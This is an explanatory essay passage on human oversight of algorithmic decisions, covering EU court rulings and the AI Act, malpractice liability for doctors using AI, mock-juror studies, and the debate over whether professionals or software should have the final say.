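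Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could seemingly avoid it by having an employee sign each one. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

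The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If the score had not counted as a decision, the company that could explain it would have had no duty to explain it to the woman. The bank could have said that a person had made the decision, but it could not have explained the score.

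Under the ruling, how a tool is used in practice matters more than its official role. By that reasoning, a hospital or university could not avoid Article 22 just by calling a score advisory. But it is hard to show that someone draws strongly on a score, because a doctor who agrees with a tool in 95 percent of cases may be copying it or may have reached the same answers without it. Comparing the decisions professionals make with and without the score gives better evidence. In Dane County the decisions hardly differed, which suggests that the score had little influence there.

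In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Eric Loomis had no such right in Wisconsin. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

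### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the design and use of AI systems. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
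- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use such systems. A hospital, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who is officially in charge of an alert but may not override it would lack the necessary authority.

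The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them this year.

| Use | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Helping a judge to research facts and law or apply the law to a case | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, for law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding admissions, marking work, or detecting cheating in exams | 2 December 2027 |
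| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices containing AI that need outside certification | 2 August 2028 |

The Act exempts some systems on the list if they do only minor or preparatory work. Software that anonymises court judgments is not high-risk. A program that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from the teacher's usual pattern is generally not high-risk either, because the teacher has already done the marking.

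Article 14 requires that someone be able to overrule the system, but not that a person examine every case. An exam board could let software mark most essays if trained staff could monitor it and change its marks. The article also does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who know about automation bias may still miss them, since even the trained doctors in Pakistan accepted planted errors.

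### Judges and exam boards

Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in force since September 2025, requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must forbid users to enter confidential information into a public system and require them to take reasonable steps to check the output. The rule applies to court staff and to judges' administrative work, but not to deciding cases.

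Standard 10.80 of California's Standards of Judicial Administration only recommends that judges take similar precautions when they use AI in deciding cases, and that they consider disclosing their use of AI in material they release to the public. It does not distinguish between asking a chatbot to explain a precedent and asking it who should win, which some judges in Pakistan did. The judge remains responsible for the decision in both cases, but a litigant may never learn how the judge reached it.

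Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has a firmer rule, published in 2024, that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a pupil's work, because its regulations require human judgement in marking. Boards can use AI to help check the quality of people's marking. The Massachusetts system, in which software alone scores most essays, would break Ofqual's rule. But the rule would not have prevented the grades of 2020, because the formula used that year did not mark any work.

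### The standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to prove that the doctor fell below the *standard of care* and that this caused the harm. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A doctor can therefore make a wrong diagnosis without being negligent. A doctor who follows a tool with an excellent record can still be negligent if a competent colleague would have seen that the tool was wrong in that case.

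The standard of care depends on what other doctors do, so it changes slowly. Richard Anderson, who heads a large physician-owned malpractice insurer, argues in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from accepted practice takes a legal risk. If most competent doctors come to use a tool, ignoring it could become riskier than using it. Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits about AI so far, so both points are predictions.

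One of the few decided cases favoured the software company. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart problems. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company can therefore avoid liability by leaving the final decision to the professional. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that the public also consistently held physicians more liable than AI companies, hospitals or regulators.

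### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments on how AI affects jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the underlying study, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

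The 1,334 participants were American adults recruited online. Each read about a radiologist being sued for missing a finding on a scan. In one version, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

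| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1 percent of its "all clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were much more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a problem if an AI had flagged it than if no AI was involved. If the AI had also missed it, they were slightly less likely to blame the radiologist than if no AI was involved, but the difference could be due to chance. Using AI therefore increased the radiologist's legal risk when the two disagreed, without clearly reducing it when they agreed.

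Information about error rates helped the radiologist substantially in the brain bleed case. The effect in the lung cancer case was smaller and could be due to chance. It makes sense for jurors to consider these rates, because if half of a tool's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one has not ignored an obvious problem.

The participants read a short summary alone, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses on what a competent radiologist would have done, listens to both sides' lawyers, and debates the verdict. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that juries matter less in countries where court-appointed experts settle the question.

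In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Anderson's warning may be right about legal doctrine but overstate how harshly jurors would treat a doctor who followed unusual advice.

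### Four outcomes and the incentive they create

A doctor who receives advice from a tool can follow or override it, and the tool can be right or wrong.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows** | The patient does well and nobody sues | The patient may be harmed, and the doctor must show that a competent colleague could have made the same mistake |
| **Doctor overrides** | The patient may be harmed, and the record shows a correct warning that the doctor dismissed | The patient does well and nobody sues |

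A doctor who saves a patient by overriding a tool's mistake gains no legal advantage over one who accepts good advice, since neither is sued. Doctors face legal risk only when a patient is harmed because they followed bad advice or dismissed a correct warning. The mock jurors' responses suggest that dismissing a correct warning carries the greater legal risk.

Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, either of which could do serious harm if it is the wrong one. Let *w* be the chance that the tool is wrong about this patient. Let *f* be the chance of losing a lawsuit after harm from following the tool, and *o* the chance after harm from overriding it. The legal risk of following is *w* × *f*, and the legal risk of overriding is (1 − *w*) × *o*. Overriding is legally safer only if:

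*w* > *o* / (*o* + *f*)

Suppose jurors are as likely to blame a doctor for following a tool that was wrong as for overriding one that was right. Overriding is then legally safer when the chance that the tool is wrong exceeds 50 percent, and the doctor's legal interest matches the patient's. If jurors are one and a half times as likely to blame the mistaken override, the threshold rises to 60 percent. A doctor who thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the tool is wrong would then be legally safer following it, although overriding it would be better for the patient.

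Scans are different because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose software flags 100 scans for a brain bleed, a radiologist thinks all of them are clear, and five of the patients do have a bleed.

| | Bleeds missed | Needless follow-ups | Lawsuits lost if every patient with a missed bleed sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist overrides all 100 flags | 5 | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Radiologist follows all 100 flags | 0 | 95 | 0 |

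The number of lawsuits comes from the 72.9 percent in the experiment. A needless follow-up can cost money, cause anxiety and expose the patient to radiation, but it seldom leads to a lawsuit. If a missed bleed is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, overriding all 100 flags avoids 95 units of harm and causes 45, but the radiologist would still be legally safer following them. If a missed bleed is 20 times as harmful, following the flags is better for patients too.

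If the software finds nothing but the radiologist suspects a bleed, ordering another test is again the legally safer choice, but this time it means overriding the software. In radiology, the fear of lawsuits therefore favours the extra test, whether the software or the radiologist prompted it. Bernstein told Bettelheim that this kind of "defensive medicine" was one concern.

Doctors might also avoid a tool altogether so that it never produces a warning that could be raised in court. Tinglong Dai, who studies business analytics at Johns Hopkins, modelled this choice. In the model, doctors consulted AI least when they were unsure how to treat a patient, which is when one would expect them to consult it most, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023). The model predates most of today's medical AI, and doctors cannot opt out of a tool that their hospital requires.

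### Proposals to share the liability

Hospitals could reduce the liability risk of a justified override by having radiologists check the scan again after disagreeing with the AI. In a follow-up experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could make jurors more likely to think the radiologist had met the duty of care. The second check takes time, but much less than another scan.

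An issue brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and technology companies would be responsible for harmful errors by tools that they require doctors to use. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

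There is a good case for making the organisation that chooses a tool pay for its faults, since it can compare products, negotiate with the maker and monitor results across thousands of patients, which a single doctor cannot do. But if using a tool "as intended" means accepting its recommendation, the shield would bring *f*, the risk from following, close to zero and leave *o*, the risk from overriding, unchanged. The threshold for overriding would then approach 100 percent, and a doctor worried about lawsuits would follow the tool even when it was almost certainly wrong. To avoid this, the shield would have to give the same protection to a doctor who examined the patient, recorded a sound reason and overrode the tool.

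## Arguments for and against giving the professional the final say

California, the EU and England's exam regulator all want to keep a person involved in decisions, and so do most professionals. In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99 percent of respondents said doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Professionals give several reasons, some of which justify only a smaller role than having the final say.

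### Facts that the tool does not have

The simplest argument for giving the professional the final say has three premises: a tool works from incomplete data, the missing facts sometimes change the right answer, and a professional can recognise when that happens. If all three are true, the professional should be able to overrule the tool.

The neurologist Lee Schwamm says in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) that a chatbot can use only the data it receives about a patient and cannot extract that information itself. This is becoming less true. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test in which Google's AMIE system questioned simulated patients in 159 consultations. Physicians approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97 percent of cases, and of how the doctors in the test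 did so in 50 percent.

A comment under an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad gives a better argument for the premise. The commenter argues that in nearly every test an AI system wins, an expert has already assembled the case and checked that it is accurate. Real records contain old mistakes that staff copy from one note to the next, so somebody has to find out what is true before anyone can reason from them. The commenter had seen one record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

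That is a good reason to have a professional check the facts, but the tool could still make the decision once those facts were entered. The professional needs the final say only when there is no time or no way to enter the missing fact. Professionals also often misjudge which extra facts matter, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. The argument works best for "broken leg" facts such as the catheter that Adam Hart saw.

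### Someone who must answer for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend the doctor's role without claiming that doctors are more accurate. Rodman co-wrote the Boston study in which o1 outperformed two physicians. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which amounts to this argument:

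1. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and often no answer is simply correct.
2. Someone must answer for that choice, especially when it departs from the guidelines.
3. Only someone who has reasoned about the decision and has a stake in the result can answer for it.
4. An AI system has no stake in the result.
5. A clinician must therefore own the decision.

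There is often no single correct treatment. A trial may have excluded patients with several illnesses, or measured survival when the patient cares more about staying at home.

It is less clear that an individual must answer for the choice. A court can order a hospital or a software company to pay compensation, and a regulator can withdraw a product. These organisations can also correct a fault for every future patient, which a doctor who has been disciplined cannot. But unlike a company's payment, individual responsibility lets a patient ask a doctor face to face why she chose one drug over another, and lets a licensing board stop a reckless doctor from practising.

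Parsons and Rodman also believe that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently. That is plausible, but accountability can also make decisions worse, as when bail judges fear news coverage or radiologists fear lawsuits. It improves decisions only if the decision-maker suffers for the same mistakes that hurt the patient or defendant.

They also say that a clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it. A doctor who approved refusals of insurance cover in batches, as patients allege Cigna's doctors did, would not meet that condition.

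### The person nearest the accident

Accountability can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its operator.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a headline, although designers had left out the gauge and managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter. In a later case, a self-driving Uber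 car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish objects that operators take the blame for other people's mistakes as well as their own. Her evidence is a few famous accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens, and in some disputes people have blamed the organisation instead. Houston's teachers sued the school district, and Gene Lokken's family sued UnitedHealth, not the care coordinators. The Alabama case fits her argument better, because the software developer escaped liability by leaving the final decision to doctors.

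Her argument is an objection to giving a professional the final say in name only. It is fair to hold a nurse responsible for accepting an alert if she had the authority to reject it, enough time to examine the patient and some idea of how often the tool is wrong. If she lacked any of these, the hospital should be responsible for the result.

### A patient's own values

Some decisions depend on what the patient wants. Suppose an operation on the neck cures the pain in 80 percent of patients but leaves 5 percent permanently hoarse. The operation is worth having if the patient thinks hoarseness is less than 16 times as bad as the cure is good (80 ÷ 5). A retired accountant might put the ratio at 3 and have the operation, while a singer might put it at 50 and refuse. A tool could not determine a patient's ratio by forecasting the outcomes more accurately.

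Medical decisions depend on the patient's values, which is a reason to give the patient the final say, though doctors infer from it that a doctor must decide. The doctor's part is to explain the options and help the patient work out what matters, and software could do some of that. To argue that a doctor should still do all of it, doctors would need to show that patients understand the choice better, or speak more honestly about it, with a person than with software.

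Schwamm argues that patients with serious illnesses need a human connection, and would want someone to look them in the eye when they learn how long they have to live. Prasad agrees, but guesses that such conversations take up about 5 percent of an oncologist's week, and thinks a nurse chosen for her bedside manner could have many of them. Patients' need for human connection does not determine who should choose their drugs.

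### Mercy and public reasons in court

One defence of human judges is that legislators cannot foresee every case, so a just court must be able to show mercy when applying the rule would be cruel, and must explain publicly why it did so. A person must therefore have the final say if only a person can do both.

Rules can allow for some mercy. Virginia, for example, could design its risk tool to count youth in an offender's favour. But a rule cannot specify in advance when to show mercy in a case that nobody foresaw, and GPT-4o showed no sign of such mercy when researchers tested it on the war crimes appeal. Judges, however, do not show mercy evenly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites several studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The power to be lenient allows judges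 to favour some people over others, which is one reason to demand public explanations.

Eric Posner doubts that AI can explain its decisions. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that language models produce plausible legal arguments that may not reflect what actually led to the decision. But he thinks human judges' written opinions also often differ from their real motives.

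A judge's stated reasons are useful even when they are not the whole truth. Lawyers can hold the judge to them in the next case, and a higher court can reject them. Higher courts could review an AI system's opinions too, but the public could not question the system at a confirmation hearing or vote it out. This difference matters most in a close case, where the law supports either result and the losing side has to accept the court's authority. Posner wants a human to decide such cases so that people can argue about the decision.

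The argument is weaker where both sides choose to do without a human judge. The American Arbitration Association already offers a platform on which AI decides disputes, and Posner suggests that AI judging could become established in private arbitration before it does in the courts.

### The teacher and the pupil

Teachers can argue that a mark is part of teaching. They know whether a pupil has been ill or has given up, and pupils may work harder for someone who knows them. The Greek teachers in the study by Goulas and colleagues repeatedly made the first point when explaining their doubts about AI grading.

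A teacher's knowledge of a pupil is a strong reason to let the teacher decide what happens after a piece of work, or after a dropout warning like Wisconsin's, but a weak reason to give the teacher the final say over exam grades. Universities and employers use a grade to find out what a pupil has learned, so raising it because she was ill would mislead them. Letting her resit the exam would be fairer. Knowing a pupil can also lead to favouritism, which anonymous marking prevents.

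Researchers could test whether pupils respond better to a teacher by giving them identical comments on an essay, telling half that their teacher wrote the comments and half that software did, and comparing the revised essays. In the British trial of LearnLM, tutors approved most of the AI's messages without changes, which suggests that a teacher may be able to maintain a relationship with pupils without writing every word.

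### Skill in reserve

Patients still need treatment when software stops working. Even Ezekiel Emanuel, a prominent advocate of autonomous medical AI, told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that hospitals would need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. People lose skills they do not use, which may suggest that doctors should keep making the decisions.

But approving a tool's decisions gives professionals less practice than making their own. The Polish endoscopists had the final say throughout, and they still found fewer growths when the software was off. Green describes an old finding from automation research that engineers install a machine because it does the job better than people, then ask those people to spot its mistakes, which is harder than the original job.

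A hospital could keep doctors in practice by making them work without the tool on some days. Suppose the tool is right in 90 percent of cases and a practised doctor in 75 percent. If doctors handle one case in ten alone, the hospital makes 15 more errors per 1,000 cases. Suppose also that the tool is out of action 1 percent of the time, and that doctors who never practise are right in only 60 percent of cases. Practice then prevents 1.5 errors per 1,000 cases, a tenth of the number it adds. On these invented figures, doctors should practise on recorded cases, where mistakes harm nobody. A hospital might still want doctors to practise more than the average outage rate would justify, because a cyberattack can disable every department at once.

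### The case against human review

Many people in medical computing have assumed that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in a BMJ journal, calls this the "fundamental theorem of informatics" and says that recent results contradict it. Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, claimed only that a person does better with a computer than without one, and most of the evidence still supports that claim.

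Emanuel and three co-authors went further in August 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI alone already equals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
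2. Its lead will grow, because AI is improving while reliance on it erodes doctors' skills.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it is also better than the two together.
4. Patients should get the care with the best results.
5. For these tasks, a doctor's review will therefore make care worse.

The claim that AI's lead over doctors will grow is a forecast, as is the essay's estimate that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. According to IT之家, Emanuel defended the essay by asking critics whether they did not expect AI to be far ahead of doctors in four years. The essay's other claims need current evidence.

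There is strong and growing evidence that AI alone does better than physicians on written and simulated cases. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 percent for 20 physicians who worked on 302 of them. Microsoft's October results, published after the essay, showed a large lead for AI on more ordinary cases too. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay dismisses a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable, since those versions are long out of date.

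There is much less evidence from real patients. In one small randomised trial from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Insulin dosing suits software unusually well, because blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose was right.

One argument against giving doctors the final say is that adding a doctor may not improve an AI's decisions and may make them worse. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The argument does not extend to radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

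These findings describe how people have used AI so far and do not establish a general rule. In two of the three GPT-4 trials, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The authors' comparison with chess also counts against their argument. They report that an unaided human last beat a computer in 2005, but that computers surpassed the best teams of people and computers only by 2017. For about 12 years, computers were better than any person, but good teams of people and computers were better than computers alone.

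Emanuel's explanation is that a doctor who corrects an AI system can also introduce errors, and that this becomes more likely as the system improves. The arithmetic in the table supports this. It assumes that a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the tool's errors and shows how many right answers in 100,000 cases the reviewer can change to wrong ones before review does more harm than good.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors by the tool | Errors corrected | Right answers the reviewer can afford to spoil |
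|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 of 90,000 (6.7%) |
| 99% | 1,000 | 600 | 600 of 99,000 (0.6%) |
| 99.9% | 100 | 60 | 60 of 99,900 (0.06%) |

In general, if the tool's accuracy is *a* and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a* of its correct answers. Few people could meet the standard in the last row. But reviewers may overrule a tool less often as it improves, and review that lowers accuracy can still help patients if it prevents the most harmful errors.

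Better answers may not mean better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji says that most of the studies measure processes, such as choosing the right test, instead of outcomes, such as recovery. Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that turned out to do patients little good. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the notes but had no clear effect on treatment failures.

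Ranji's general point is right, but the Kenyan trial does not refute the essay. The officers kept the final say, so the trial did not test AI working alone. And if AI must be judged by outcomes, doctors should be too. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong.

The most quoted reply from John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, is that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks" (The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, 2026). On its own, this does not answer the argument, because even if a doctor must fit the tasks together, a hospital could let software choose the insulin dose and leave the overall plan to the doctor. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte also asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency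 department. Many people would say no today, but new evidence could change their answer, and some patients have no doctor available.

Whyte's better objection, reported by IT之家, is based on a February 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. A system that works alone depends on what frightened or confused people tell it, and simulated patients may be much easier to question.

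In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author reject the medical societies' view that doctors must always have the final say, and call for trials of care with AI in control. Ranji also wants comparisons in real clinics, with patients' health as the outcome. Emanuel says that regulatory, liability and payment rules are obstacles because none of them allows for care without a clinician.

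### What each side stands to gain

Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI and is run by his son Neal. The Medical Republic, which is hostile to the essay, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health care. All three could profit if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's review.

The AMA also has interests, since it represents people whose income and status depend on patients needing a doctor, and it campaigns on what Medicare pays them. Its policy is that AI cannot hold a physician's licence (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Doctors have also used Whyte's argument against delegating their work to other people. *The practice of medicine is not a to-do list* (Yakoub, 2026), published a month before the *JAMA* essay on the website of the British Medical Association, a doctors'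 union, argued that delegating doctors' work and treating it as a list of tasks could undermine doctors' value to patients. Abbott would have seen this as a profession defending its jurisdiction.

These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they do not make either side wrong. Prasad points out that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. The AMA's position has become more open to evidence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that in a framework issued in October, the association said AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, which implies that AI could earn it.

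### Review as an excuse for a bad tool

While Emanuel complains that people spoil good tools, Green argues that the promise of human review helps bad tools get adopted. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement, though none defined it precisely. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require, but that officials treat it as a safeguard and so adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject.

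One of his examples is a Detroit man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said the software had not failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time. A detective should have checked the match, but the chief had chosen to use the software. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

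Green wrote in 2021, before LLMs were in wide use, and the evidence since then is mixed. Doctors in Pakistan accepted many planted errors, but the judge in Dane County avoided unnecessary cash bail better than the risk score did. Green's conclusion still holds, because he does not claim that human review always fails. He wants an agency to show that review works for a particular tool, and then get public approval, before using the tool. These steps cause delay, which also harms people if the tool is better than what it would replace.

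### Dividing cases by type

Several arrangements lie between giving every decision to a professional and giving them all to software. Green would divide decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy tests have shown the tool to be.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool deserves little trust | Mainly people, with the tool only if research shows that it helps | People alone |
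| Tool deserves trust | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only if research shows that it helps |

Dividing the work between doctors and algorithms avoids the waste of having a doctor approve thousands of answers that are almost always right. The Swedish mammogram trial showed that this can work, although a radiologist still read every scan.

Someone has to decide which cases need a professional's judgement, and they can get this wrong. If a clinic let software handle colds without a professional, the software would need to recognise a case like that of the Kenyan baby with a heart defect. People also disagree about which decisions need discretion, as the different rules on essay marking in Massachusetts and England show.

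### Independent second opinions

A hospital could have the doctor and the tool assess each case independently and send disagreements to a second doctor. If the doctor is right in 80 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the tool in 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated, the second doctor would review about 260 cases but would not see the roughly 20 in which both are wrong.

- In 720 cases both are right, and in 20 both are wrong.
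- In 180 cases only the tool is right, and in 80 only the doctor is.

The second doctor therefore sees 260 cases. If she is right in 80 percent of them, the total number of correct decisions rises to 928, more than the tool's 900. But disputed cases are often hard. If she is right in only 60 percent, the total falls to 876, and the hospital would do better to trust the tool. To be worth consulting, she must be right in more than 69 percent (180 ÷ 260), which is how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the first doctor.

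Having the doctor and the tool answer separately takes a doctor's time in every case, and it works less well if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Its advantage over ordinary review is that neither answer can influence the other. Green cites experiments in which asking people to decide before they saw an algorithm's advice improved the results.

### Recorded reasons and appeals

An employer can let professionals override a tool if they write down why. The child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Green lists this among the arrangements researchers should test, so its benefits are unproven.

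If staff wrote down their reasons for overriding the tool, a hospital could compare the overrides with patients' outcomes and learn which reasons tend to be good. To avoid rewarding staff for simply agreeing, the hospital could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where they accepted the tool's advice. The records would be more informative if staff could give a hunch as their reason, since intuitions as sound as the neonatal nurses' can be hard to explain.

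A right of appeal lets software decide first and brings in a person only if someone objects. This saves the most professional time, and it would have helped the best pupil in a weak school in 2020. Green objects that it leaves the work of challenging a decision to people already harmed by it, many of whom do not know they can appeal or cannot afford to. The low appeal rates in Medicare Advantage support his objection.

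Appeals also reveal errors in only one direction. A pupil complains about a mark that is too low but not about one that is too high. A patient whom software wrongly classifies as healthy has no reason to appeal until symptoms appear. An exam board or hospital that relies on appeals would therefore also need people to check a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.
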